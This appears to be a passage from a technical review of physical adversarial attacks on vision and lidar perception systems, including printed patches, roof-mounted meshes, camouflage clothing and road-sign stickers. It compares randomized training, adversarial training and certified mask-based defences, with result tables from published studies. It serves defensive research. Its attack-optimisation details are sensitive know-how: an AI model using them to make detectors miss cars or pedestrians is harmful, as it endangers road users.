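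This result is less relevant to defence than the title might suggest. Each victim learned in only one version of its environment, so the experiment did not test whether randomized training makes a policy harder to attack. The attacker also changed the observations directly, without using a patch or object. Pan and colleagues show their results only as graphs.

Physical attacks can also transfer to unknown models. In simulation, a mustard bottle optimised against one network attracted grippers controlled by three other network designs in 57% to 71% of runs, compared with 79% for the network it was optimised against. Keeping a model secret is therefore only a partial defence.

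### From the screen to the printed patch

Real conditions weaken patches, sometimes severely. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, optimised patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, against two object detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch inserted digitally, and 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial printer costing about $35,000. The printed patches had less than a quarter of the digital effect. Biton and colleagues blame inaccurate printed colours and camera noise. Even in a controlled room, 78% of pixels changed on average between photographs taken 30 seconds apart.

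*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) reports a gap of up to 64% between how well a patch works digitally and how well it works in print. The study tested a printed patch against the object detector YOLOv3 in a fixed indoor scene and tried to reproduce each condition digitally. It measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Under a coloured lamp, the detector scored 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital version, whose colours were matched as closely as the researchers could manage. The 64% is the relative difference between these two scores. It applies to one colour of light, and patches typically lose less.

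Very bright light disabled the printed patch completely once parts of the image turned pure white, which could happen because Schack and colleagues had fixed the camera's exposure time. Dimmer light made little difference, and the digital patch worked at every brightness. Tilting either patch sideways or backwards by up to about 40 degrees did little to weaken it, although the digital patch was stronger throughout.

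Digital tests can also misjudge the effect of viewing angle. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to road signs, books and other objects in seven real scenes. Within a metre, the patches succeeded in 63% of images at angles below 15 degrees, 30% between 15 and 45 degrees, and 0.2% beyond 45 degrees. The usual digital method, which warps a flat picture of the patch to fit the view, predicted 60% for the steepest angles. But steep angles don't reliably stop the attack. At one to three metres, the printed patches succeeded in 67% of images taken beyond 45 degrees.

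Two studies compared digital and physical tests of patches seen from the air. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the patch that was strongest in digital tests was generally not the strongest in the real world. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a rate of 0.121 in simulation and an upper bound of 0.133 from physical tests on model vehicles. The physical tests produced too little data to show whether there was a gap between the two.

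Attackers can reduce these losses by including them in the optimisation. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on VLA models, trains a small network on photographs of a printed colour chart to predict how printing and the camera change each colour. Biton and colleagues avoided printing by projecting the patch onto the object, photographing it and adjusting it in place. This works only if the object stays still and the attacker can set up a projector. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), on universal patches against VLA models, suggests that a real arm's smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy still partly compensate for wrong decisions.

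### Variation after printing and variation in training

A printed patch can't adapt, so a new lamp or camera angle may take it outside the range of conditions it was optimised for. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT guarantees nothing outside the distribution of transformations the attacker chose. Varying the conditions during the model's training is different, because an attacker with access to the trained model can still optimise a new patch against it. A patch's failure under an unexpected lamp is therefore no evidence that training the model under random lighting would have stopped it.

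Schack and colleagues note that every YOLO version trains with random changes of geometry and colour, yet the patch they tested worked well against a YOLO detector in ordinary light. Without a version trained on unaltered images for comparison, we can't tell whether the augmentation made the attack any harder.

The range of conditions a patch has to survive also depends on where the robot works. Even if a robot arm was trained in a thousand simulated rooms, a patch only has to survive the light and camera positions in the one kitchen where the arm works.

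Randomized training could even make averaging easier for the attacker, because a network that responds the same way under every lamp also has the same weaknesses under each. In the linear example, this would raise the share of views in which a pixel has its most common sign from 60% towards 100%, and the effect of the averaged patch from 2.5 towards 12.5. Training may also make the weights smaller, which would weaken the patch, and none of these experiments measured which effect is larger.

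After training, a defender can still vary the input, for instance by randomly rotating or recolouring each image before it reaches the model. Athalye and colleagues warn that an attacker can average over those changes too. Chen and colleagues found that fixed filters did little better in simulation. OpenVLA's failure rate was still about 87% with compression, added noise, blur or reduced colour depth. Overexposure and coloured light weakened Schack and colleagues' patch far more, but a defender can't count on them because the attacker may be able to choose a well-lit spot.

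## Objects on car roofs: random and optimised shapes in lidar training

In one lidar experiment, training a detector on random objects protected it almost as well as training it on optimised ones. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed a single object that hid 77% of cars from the detector when placed on their roofs. They then retrained the detector, once with random roof objects and once with optimised ones, and designed a new attack against each version. This is the best evidence so far that randomization can stop an optimised physical object, but it could have worked for several reasons.

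### How a roof object hides a car

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each marking where a laser beam hit something. PIXOR, the detector in the main experiment, divides the space around the vehicle into small cells, marks each cell as occupied or empty, and processes the grid as a map seen from above. It outputs boxes around the cars it detects, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The attacker's object is a mesh, a closed surface made of flat triangles. It starts as a slightly flattened sphere with 162 corners, called vertices, and the attack moves the vertices. Each vertex has to stay within 70 cm of the centre horizontally and 50 cm vertically. A program computes where the lidar's beams would hit the mesh and adds those points to a recorded scan from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The program finds the roof by fitting a model car to the scanned points and taking the top 20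 cm.

The program keeps all of the car's own points, but the extra points above the car change the pattern that the network has learned to recognise, and the confidence score falls.

The attack looks for the mesh that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(y,s)}-\mathrm{IoU}(y^*,y)\,\log(1-s)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 .$$

Here $y^*$ is the car's true box, and the first sum runs over the detector's boxes $y$ near it, each with confidence $s$. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The term $-\log(1-s)$ is large when the confidence is high and falls to zero when the confidence is zero, so the attacker has to suppress every box that overlaps the car. In the second sum, $\delta_i$ is the offset of vertex $i$ from the average position of its neighbours. The small factor $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalises rough surfaces.

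PIXOR's cells are either full or empty, so moving a vertex slightly usually changes nothing, and the attacker can't calculate which way to move it. Tu and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the detector's outputs. It scores each of 16 candidate meshes by its average effect over 100 examples and keeps the best. It replaces the others with mixtures of earlier candidates, favouring those with high scores, and randomly changes some of them.

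The same mesh had to work on every car in every scene. An attack succeeded if the detector had found the car before the mesh was added but no longer produced a box with an IoU above 0.7. This is a fairly broad definition of hiding a car, because a box of the right size placed 75 cm too far forward on a four-metre car counts as a miss.

### Random shapes and a cheap adversary

To make a random object, the program scatters between 50 and 200 points around a centre, using a bell curve with a spread of 0.5. It joins them into a solid block of tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces), then randomly removes up to 300 tetrahedra from the outside without splitting the block. The surface of what remains is a "watertight" mesh, one with no holes. In each training scene, the program puts one of these objects on the roof of a randomly chosen car.

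If the spread is in metres, the outermost points usually lie more than a metre from the centre. Many of the random objects would then have been larger and more jagged than anything the attacker could use, which would make them a demanding kind of augmentation.

Full adversarial training would optimise a new mesh before every update to the detector, which Tu and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. Instead, they alternated between updating the mesh once and updating the detector once. They replaced the mesh with a new random one every 30 steps, so each mesh in adversarial training was a random object improved by at most 30 updates.

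### How well the defended detectors did

The table gives the share of cars that each object hid from PIXOR. For the six common objects, the attack could move each vertex by up to 3 cm, shift the object by up to 10 cm, and rotate it freely.

| Object on the roof | Not optimised, no defence | Optimised, no defence | Optimised, random meshes in training | Optimised, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
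| Free-form mesh | – | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Training with random meshes reduced the success rate of the free-form attack by 62.9 percentage points, and adversarial training reduced it by 66.5. Randomization therefore achieved about 95% of the reduction that adversarial training did. For the common objects, it achieved 85% to 98%.

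Performance on clean data hardly changed. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 74.37 without a defence, 74.92 with random meshes and 73.97 with adversarial training. A general improvement from retraining is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Tu and colleagues optimised the free-form mesh again against each defended detector, so that attack was adaptive. They are less explicit about whether they did the same for the common objects. Another of their experiments, in which they trained PIXOR twice without any defence and changed only the random seed, shows why this matters. A mesh made for the first version hid 77.3% of cars from it but only 53.9% from the second. A mesh made for the second version hid 72.1%. If they had tested the second version only with the first mesh, retraining alone would have seemed to reduce the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points.

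The two undefended versions also differed by 5 points in how vulnerable they were to their own meshes, more than the 3.6 points between the two defences. Adversarial training did better against all seven objects, but those results come from the same two trained detectors, and another pair might have shown a smaller or larger gap. Both defences were clearly far better than none.

The 95% figure also makes it easy to overlook the remaining failures. After the detector was trained with random meshes, optimised couches and tables still hid more than twice as many cars as they did after adversarial training.

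### Why random shapes worked so well

Part of the attack's effect came from novelty, because cars in the training data rarely carried anything on their roofs. Tu and colleagues found that unmodified furniture and sports equipment hid 14% to 27% of cars from the undefended detector, between a third and three-fifths of what the optimised versions achieved. Training with random roof objects should remove much of this novelty effect.

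But random training must have done more than remove the effect of novelty. If that were all it did, the optimised couch should still have hidden about 45% of cars (68.6% minus 23.3%). It hid 12.4%, fewer than an ordinary couch had hidden from the undefended detector. All six common objects follow this pattern. Novelty seems an even weaker explanation for the free-form mesh, since the sphere from which the attack starts had little effect on a variant of PIXOR.

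However, subtracting the percentages may underrate the effect of novelty, because detection depends on a threshold. If an unfamiliar couch lowers the confidence score almost to the point where the detector misses the car, a small optimised change is then enough to hide the car. Training on random objects could raise the score enough that the same change no longer does so. This is an inference, and testing it would require knowing how many cars ordinary couches hid from the defended detectors, which Tu and colleagues do not report.

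Another possible reason is that the attacker had few independent choices, so random shapes could come fairly close to the worst one. The mesh has 486 coordinates, but the smoothness penalty ties neighbouring vertices together, and the lidar records only a coarse outline. Its beams are about 0.4 degrees apart vertically, or 14 cm at 20 metres, so about seven rows of points fall on an object one metre tall. PIXOR then reduces these points to full and empty cells.

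Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one of their results counts against it. Optimisation tripled the couch's success rate while moving its vertices by no more than 3 cm. If those tiny changes caused the increase, fine detail matters a great deal. But the attack could also turn the couch, and a couch lying across the roof may be much more confusing than one lying along it. The results don't separate the effect of turning the couch from the effect of changing its shape.

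The comparison may also make randomization look better than it is, because the adversarial training was weak. Its meshes began as random objects and were improved at most 30 times, against a detector that kept changing, whereas the final attack ran for far longer against a fixed detector. The experiment therefore compared random shapes with slightly improved random shapes, so similar results are unsurprising. This explanation fits the results for the canoe, which is thin and 3.5 metres long, unlike most of the random meshes, and still hid nearly a fifth of cars under either defence. Tu and colleagues suggest that full adversarial training might close the remaining gap, but they did not try it.

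Finally, the genetic algorithm may have missed better attacks. Tu and colleagues checked this on a PIXOR variant whose cells record the density of points, which lets an attacker calculate how each vertex affects the score. The genetic algorithm did almost as well on this variant as an attack with full access to the network. However, they ran the check only on an undefended detector. Harmful shapes are rarer on a defended one, so a search that relies on random changes may have more trouble finding them. A stronger attack could therefore exceed the 14.4% success rate. An attacker targeting one car on one street could also optimise a shape for that car alone.

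PIXOR was an easy target to begin with. The best mesh hid only 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN, which works on the raw points without dividing space into cells, and it hid almost none close to the sensor. When Tu and colleagues changed only PIXOR's input format, it became much harder to attack. They tested the defences only on the original PIXOR, so random meshes may help other detectors more or less than they help PIXOR.

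### Adding a camera

Many self-driving systems combine lidar with cameras, so an attacker can vary an object's colours as well as its shape. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, put painted meshes on car roofs and tested them against MMF, a detector that uses both sensors. The shape again had 486 coordinates, and the paint had 24,000 colour values. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the car or reported a nonexistent car elsewhere.

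On XENITH, a large set of recordings from North American cities, random shapes with random paint succeeded 9.17% of the time. Meshes optimised only through the lidar succeeded 15.33% of the time. Those optimised only through the camera succeeded 49.59% of the time, and optimising through the lidar as well raised this only to 49.76%.

With lidar alone, the optimised mesh was less than twice as effective as a random one, but with paint it was more than five times as effective. One would expect this difference if randomization works best when the attacker has few choices. Tu and colleagues, however, conclude more simply that the features a network extracts from images are easier to corrupt, and their results fit that explanation equally well.

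They then tried three defences. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from images, left the success rate at 49.60%. They suspect that a mesh designed to work from many angles doesn't depend on fine detail. The filters in the previous section also did little against textures optimised over many views. Adversarial training reduced success to 14.97%. Adding a component that smooths the network's internal image features lowered it to 10.82%, and average precision fell slightly, from 84.64 to 83.97.

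This adversarial training used a stronger attack than in 2020, updating the mesh five times for every update to the detector and improving the same mesh throughout instead of starting again. Tu and colleagues do not state in the main paper whether they optimised a new mesh against each defended detector, so the true success rates could be higher. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) describes adversarial training and input transformations as ineffective for detectors that combine sensors.

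The best defence was also uneven, cutting the share of hidden cars from 43.15% to 3.57% but that of phantom cars only from 11.77% to 7.53%. MMF combines the sensors by matching lidar points with pixels, and it can match a pixel on the painted mesh with a point far behind the mesh. The paint then affects what the detector finds in the distance. Tu and colleagues think correcting this requires a better way of combining the sensors, because the mismatch is partly a geometric error.

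They did not train any detector on random painted meshes, so there is no camera version of the 2020 comparison. Such training might not help much, because random meshes made the undefended detector fail in only 9% of cases and would therefore provide few examples of failure. But failures on random shapes were also uncommon in the 2020 study, and training on those shapes still worked.

### How much a plain sphere can do

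The 2020 attack is weaker than it first seemed, at least on other detectors. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it and tested it on five such detectors. They also tested a plain, unoptimised sphere and their own version of the attack, which uses a different measure of attack quality and a simpler optimiser. The table shows the percentage by which each object reduced the original average precision on KITTI, for boxes seen from above.

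| Detector | Plain sphere | 2020 attack, rebuilt | 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% | 12.2% | 23.3% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 15.5% | 23.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

These figures measure the fall in average precision, not the share of cars that disappeared, so they can't be compared with the 77.3% for PIXOR. But they show that the 2020 method can fail to find much stronger attacks. On PV-RCNN, the shape it produced was less effective than the sphere it started from. Cheng and colleagues did not test PIXOR or any defences, so nobody knows how well the newer attack would work against a detector trained on random meshes. Still, their result is a good reason to treat 14.4% as a minimum.

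The same experiments make novelty look more important. When Cheng and colleagues scored boxes in three dimensions, which also requires the right height, the sphere caused between 37% and 67% of the damage done by the 2025 attack. When they moved the objects from KITTI's recorded streets to scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, the sphere was about as effective as the optimised meshes on three of the five detectors. Most of the benefit of optimisation had disappeared in the new setting, but an object on the roof still impaired detection. Training with random roof objects is a natural remedy for that remaining effect.

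Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of mesh vertices from 12 to 642 and settled on 162 as the best. Using more vertices gave the attacker more freedom but did not reliably help. This fits the idea that lidar records too little detail for an attacker to exploit, although larger meshes may simply be harder to optimise.

Results for pedestrians are similar. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 3D models of people carrying objects such as umbrellas and boxes, and searched for the combinations of object, action and pose that lidar detectors were most likely to miss. Random combinations succeeded 71.0% of the time on average across six detectors, and optimised ones 87.7%. The attacker chose from a list of ordinary objects, so a random choice often worked nearly as well as the best one. In outdoor tests with real people, real objects and a 128-beam lidar, the optimised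 combinations hid the person in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the detector. A detector trained on people carrying random objects might do much better, but Li and colleagues studied only attacks.

They also rebuilt the 2020 attack and measured a success rate of 79.3% against PointRCNN, compared with 32.3% for the original. But they changed the targets to simulated pedestrians and defined success differently. Success rates from different lidar experiments are therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

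### Newer detectors

PIXOR dates from 2018, and the comparison between random and optimised meshes appears not to have been repeated on a newer detector.

Recent work concentrates on attackers who edit the lidar data directly. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two recent detectors with two older ones and found the recent ones just as vulnerable overall. The kind of attack mattered more than the detector's age. Adding points, the closest of their attacks to a roof object, reduced average precision for cars on one dataset by 85% for the older PointPillars and 32% for its newer relative PillarNeSt. Shifting existing points affected PillarNeSt more, with a 20% reduction compared with 10% for PointPillars. The researchers recommend adversarial augmentation but give no results for it.

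*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit that could make such tests easier to repeat, but its attacks on detectors move, remove or insert individual points, and none places a solid object in the scene. *Adv3D* (2023) optimises the shapes of whole vehicles and measures their effect on a complete driving system over time instead of on single scans. It leaves training on those shapes to future work.

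Training on optimised shapes can also help detectors find cars that have not been attacked. In *3D-VField* (2021), detectors trained on adversarially deformed cars became much better at finding damaged cars and rare car models. The deformations came from attacks on PointPillars alone, but the other detectors improved too. Adversarial training made some image networks worse at handling fog and changes in contrast, however. The results may differ because a dented car resembles an adversarially deformed one much more than fog resembles pixel noise.

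## Image classifiers and detectors: random patches, masks and optimised patches in training

In the most direct test on images, training on random patches gave little or no protection against optimised ones, unlike training on random roof objects in lidar. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained the same small network design separately on patches with random content and patches with optimised content, then built new attacks against each version. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes.

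### Random and optimised content

The patch measured 8 by 8 pixels on an image of 32 by 32. It had to stay out of the central 10 by 10 pixels, so that it couldn't simply cover the object. A program built a separate patch for each image, starting with random colours in a random position and adjusting the colours step by step to increase the classifier's error. After each adjustment, it tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the move that increased the error most, if any did. Another version needed less computation because it tried only one random direction per step.

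During adversarial training, half the images in each batch carried such patches, built in 25 steps against the current network, and the other half were clean. In some versions, the patch's position was fixed or random and the program optimised only its content. In the final test, the attacker made 33 attempts on each image, with 100 or 1,000 steps per attempt, and needed only one to succeed. The table gives the percentage of images each network got wrong when the attacker optimised both content and position.

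| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 |
| Random content, random position | 9.1 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 79.9 |
| Optimised content, fixed position | 10.1 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimised content, random position | 9.1 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Optimised content, one direction tried per step | 8.7 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
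| Optimised content, four directions tried per step | 8.8 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

When patches were placed at random positions, training on optimised instead of random content reduced the error under attack from 99.9% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.9% to 16.4% on signs. Varying the position also mattered, since on signs a network trained on optimised patches in one fixed place did worse than the one trained on random content in random positions. None of these training methods reduced accuracy on clean images by much.

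Optimising the position as well is less clearly worthwhile, because trying four directions makes each step take five times as much computation. When Rao and colleagues gave every method equal computation per patch, random positions did best on CIFAR-10, with an error of 35.7% compared with 56.5% for the four-direction search. On signs, the one-direction search did best.

Random patches would have looked useful in a weaker test. An attack with ten steps, three attempts per image and no search over positions fooled the network trained on random patches 54.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the normal network. With 100 steps and 30 attempts, the attack fooled the network trained on random patches 99.4% of the time. Training on random patches had made successful attacks take longer to find but had not eliminated them.

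Random training failed here but worked in the lidar experiment, even though the patch has only 192 colour values and the roof mesh had 486 coordinates. This is probably because an image classifier receives every pixel of a patch, so more of the attacker's choices affect the output.

The attack was also harsher than a physical one, since an attacker can't print a new sticker for every camera frame. Rao and colleagues therefore also tried universal patches on CIFAR-10, though all their tests were digital. For one target class, these patches produced an error of 74.8% on the normal network and 9.1% on the network trained with the four-direction search, which is about its error on clean images. They give no such figure for the network trained on random patches, so training on random patches may protect better against universal attacks than the table suggests.

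### Detectors, patches and clothing

A classifier labels a whole image, but cars and robots usually need a detector, which also finds each object. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on optimised patches and faint optimised noise at the same time, then tested them against printable patches and clothing designed to hide the wearer.

For each training image, the program picks a random square within an object's box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It computes how strongly each small square affects the detector's error and keeps the most influential half. Pixels in those squares may change by up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels. Every pixel in the image may also change by up to 4 levels, which is barely visible. The noise covers the large areas that a patterned outfit would fill. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tried covering such areas with larger patches, but these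 hid so much of the object that training went badly.

The method uses one gradient calculation to update both the detector and the perturbation. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, against 34 hours for an existing method that uses only the faint noise, according to the appendix of *PBCAT*. Both training runs started from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet.

The researchers tested the main detector, Faster R-CNN, against three attacks. AdvPatch places a patch on each person in a photograph. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers it with a pattern that resembles camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, the researchers rendered a 3D person in front of photographed backgrounds. All the attacks were adaptive, with full access to each defended detector. The table gives average precision for finding people, on a scale from 0 to 100, where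 a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | – | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | – | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The ordinary detector missed almost everyone wearing the clothing, while the full method still found many of them. The full method had never trained on clothing patterns, so some of its protection carried over to a new type of attack.

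Ten other defences, most of which filter the image or remove suspicious areas, did much worse against clothing, with none scoring above 6.0 on either pattern. Jedi, the best of them, scored 64.4 against AdvPatch, which was better than training with faint noise alone.

The row for square patches is surprising because training only on optimised patches left the detector no better against AdvPatch than ordinary training, although similar training had worked for Rao and colleagues' classifiers. One possible reason is the limit of 64 brightness levels, which doesn't apply to a printed patch. Optimising the patches in training therefore doesn't guarantee a useful defence. The choice of pixels also mattered. When the program kept a random half of the small squares and still optimised their content, the scores fell to 59.0, 14.2 and 47.0.

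The gains also depended on the detector. On FCOS, a simpler design, the score under AdvPatch rose only from 53.9 to 58.0 with PBCAT, and fell to 29.9 with training on faint noise alone. On DN-DETR, a newer design, PBCAT raised the AdvPatch score from 2.4 to 56.3, but the score under AdvTexture reached only 16.8.

Li, Zhu and colleagues ran a physical test using four videos of people wearing the printed clothing, supplied by the researchers who had designed it. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them. This is much weaker evidence than the digital tests, because Li, Zhu and colleagues give no frame counts and the clothes came from earlier attacks on other detectors. They did not train a detector on random patches or test ordinary patterned clothing. Their results show that optimised training can work, but not how much of its benefit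 random training would have provided.

### Stickers on real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial training stopped most patch attacks on traffic-sign detectors, although the patches were less effective than earlier tests had suggested. The benchmark contains 14,651 signs in real street photographs. It stores the viewing angle and lighting for each sign, so a program can insert a digital patch with roughly the right perspective, brightness and contrast.

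They trained three detectors normally and then with patches that were newly optimised for each sign and placed at random positions on it. The attacker had full access to each trained detector and used five example images to make one patch per type of sign. The table gives the percentage of signs each detector missed or misclassified, first after normal training and then after adversarial training.

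| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 / 3.1 | 18.5 / 21.0 | 14.1 / 9.4 |
| 10 by 10 inches | 15.4 / 3.8 | 33.7 / 22.5 | 32.0 / 1.8 |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4 / 6.1 | 42.7 / 27.1 | 35.4 / 1.2 |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50.0 / 13.9 | 72.8 / 57.7 | 62.8 / 3.6 |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from the two smaller patch sizes, but YOLOF still failed on more than half the signs against two large patches.

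Unexpectedly, the defended DINO detector missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to certain patches. It may have learned to associate patches with signs, since patches in training appeared on signs. Li, Zhu and colleagues were concerned about a similar shortcut, in which a detector uses the patch to locate the bounding box, so they randomised the patch's position and left about half the objects without patches. A random control, such as plain coloured stickers, would help test for this shortcut. If the stickers also made DINO find more signs, the low error under attack would partly reflect the shortcut.

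Most further attacks on the defended detectors failed. On a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs, a small patch made for one sign succeeded against the defended Faster R-CNN 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a patch made for the whole group. For DINO, the rates were 2.7% and 0.1%. Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the defended detectors are robust, and ask for more tests.

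Realistic rendering weakened the attacks considerably. On the same simpler benchmark, small patches succeeded against the ordinary Faster R-CNN 39.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% when the researchers built and tested them on artificial signs pasted onto backgrounds. Lighting made more difference than perspective. Adding random colour changes or noise while optimising the patches, a form of EOT, hardly changed their success rate.

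### Recognising that a patch is there

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) compared ordinary augmentations for detecting patches in images and found almost no difference between them. It trained a simple classifier on features from a vision transformer, a common image network, to separate clean images from images containing a patch. It used one optimised patch for training and nine others for testing. The study did not test whether an image classifier or robot behaves correctly under attack.

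| Augmentation in training | New patches | New patches with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| RandAugment (randomly chosen standard changes) | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Cutout | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Strong colour and geometry changes | 0.86 | 0.81 |

These accuracies are too close to favour any method. Kumar and Agarwal also tried random noise in training and report a fall from 85.26% to 79.81%, which they take as evidence that noise doesn't help. But after rounding, the unaugmented system had the same scores on the two tests, so the fall may come from the noisy test images rather than the noisy training.

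The ten patches were also fixed in advance, and nobody optimised them against the patch recogniser. An adaptive attacker would look for a patch that both fools the classifier and evades the recogniser. The best system was about 99% accurate at recognising patches it had trained on, which is another reason not to judge a defence by familiar patches.

Adding noise to the input of a network that wasn't trained on noisy images doesn't disable a patch either. In the same study, the ten patches succeeded against one standard classifier, ResNet-50, in 7.0% of cases on otherwise clean images and in 27.7% when the images also had Gaussian noise.

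### When noise or masks give a guarantee

Noise and masks can give a guarantee if the system also applies them at run time and combines the resulting outputs by a fixed rule. The system is then certified for an image if there is a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes its output. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu et al., 2025) gives randomized smoothing, the version that uses noise, as an example of a certified defence.

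In randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each and returns the most common label. Suppose the network labels a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies correctly, with $p$ above one half. Then no change $\delta$ to the image can alter the majority as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same bell-curve function as in Ford and colleagues' distance formula. A network's answer on one image can flip after a tiny change, but the share of votes changes gradually. Shifting the image a little shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In practice, the system estimates $p$ from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

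Training on noisy images raises $p$. Without it, the network would usually mislabel too many noisy copies. But the formula would also hold for a network that reached the same $p$ without such training.

This guarantee is far too small for most patches. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a 99% vote certify changes up to a length of 0.58. An 8 by 8 colour patch that changes each of its 192 values by 0.5 has a length of 6.9. Certifying that change with the same vote would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3, three times the range from black to white, which would obscure most of the picture. Li, Zhu and colleagues judge that certified methods for detectors are slow and work only for very small perturbations.

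Masks suit patches better, because covering a patch removes it, however strong it is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a rule that uses two rounds of masks. Suppose a picture of a sign that says 30 is divided into quarters A, B, C and D and, for simplicity, that any patch the attacker adds lies entirely within one quarter. The defender first tests the clean picture, covering each quarter alone and then each pair of quarters. The network classifies the sign as 30 in all ten tests.

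The attacker now puts a patch in A that makes the network read 80. The network reads 30 when A is covered, but 80 when B, C or D is covered, because the patch is still visible. A simple majority vote would therefore return 80. PatchCleanser instead checks the minority answer by adding a second mask. Covering A together with B, C or D gives 30 every time, so the system returns 30.

A cleverer attacker might design a patch that makes the network read 50 when B is covered, hoping the system will accept this minority answer. But covering A as well hides the patch, so the network reads 30, and the system rejects 50 because the answers disagree. If the four single-mask answers all agree, they must agree on 30, since that is the answer with A covered. If 30 is the majority answer, every false minority answer fails the second round and the system returns 30 by default. This argument doesn't depend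 on the patch's content, so the proof covers every pattern an attacker could print.

Without the vote, the proof fails because the network would receive the whole picture with the patch in view, and the ten tests used only pictures without a patch. The tests therefore put no limit on its answer, even if it trained on millions of randomly masked signs. Training on masks only makes a network more likely to pass the tests, and a network that had never trained on masks would have the same guarantee if it passed them.

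A patch can straddle two quarters, so in practice the masks have to overlap. *PatchCURE* (2023) explains that if the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the masks are $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. On ImageNet, with a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images and classified 83.9% of clean ones correctly.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested training with masks and PatchCleanser's voting rule separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on traffic signs, with and without random pairs of masks over the images, and ran each version with and without the rule. The patches covered 2.4% of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

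| Training | Rule at test time | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.2 | 76.6 | – |
| Ordinary | Two rounds of masks | 96.1 | 74.6 | 4.8 |
| Random masks | None | 97.9 | 80.7 | – |
| Random masks | Two rounds of masks | 93.7 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

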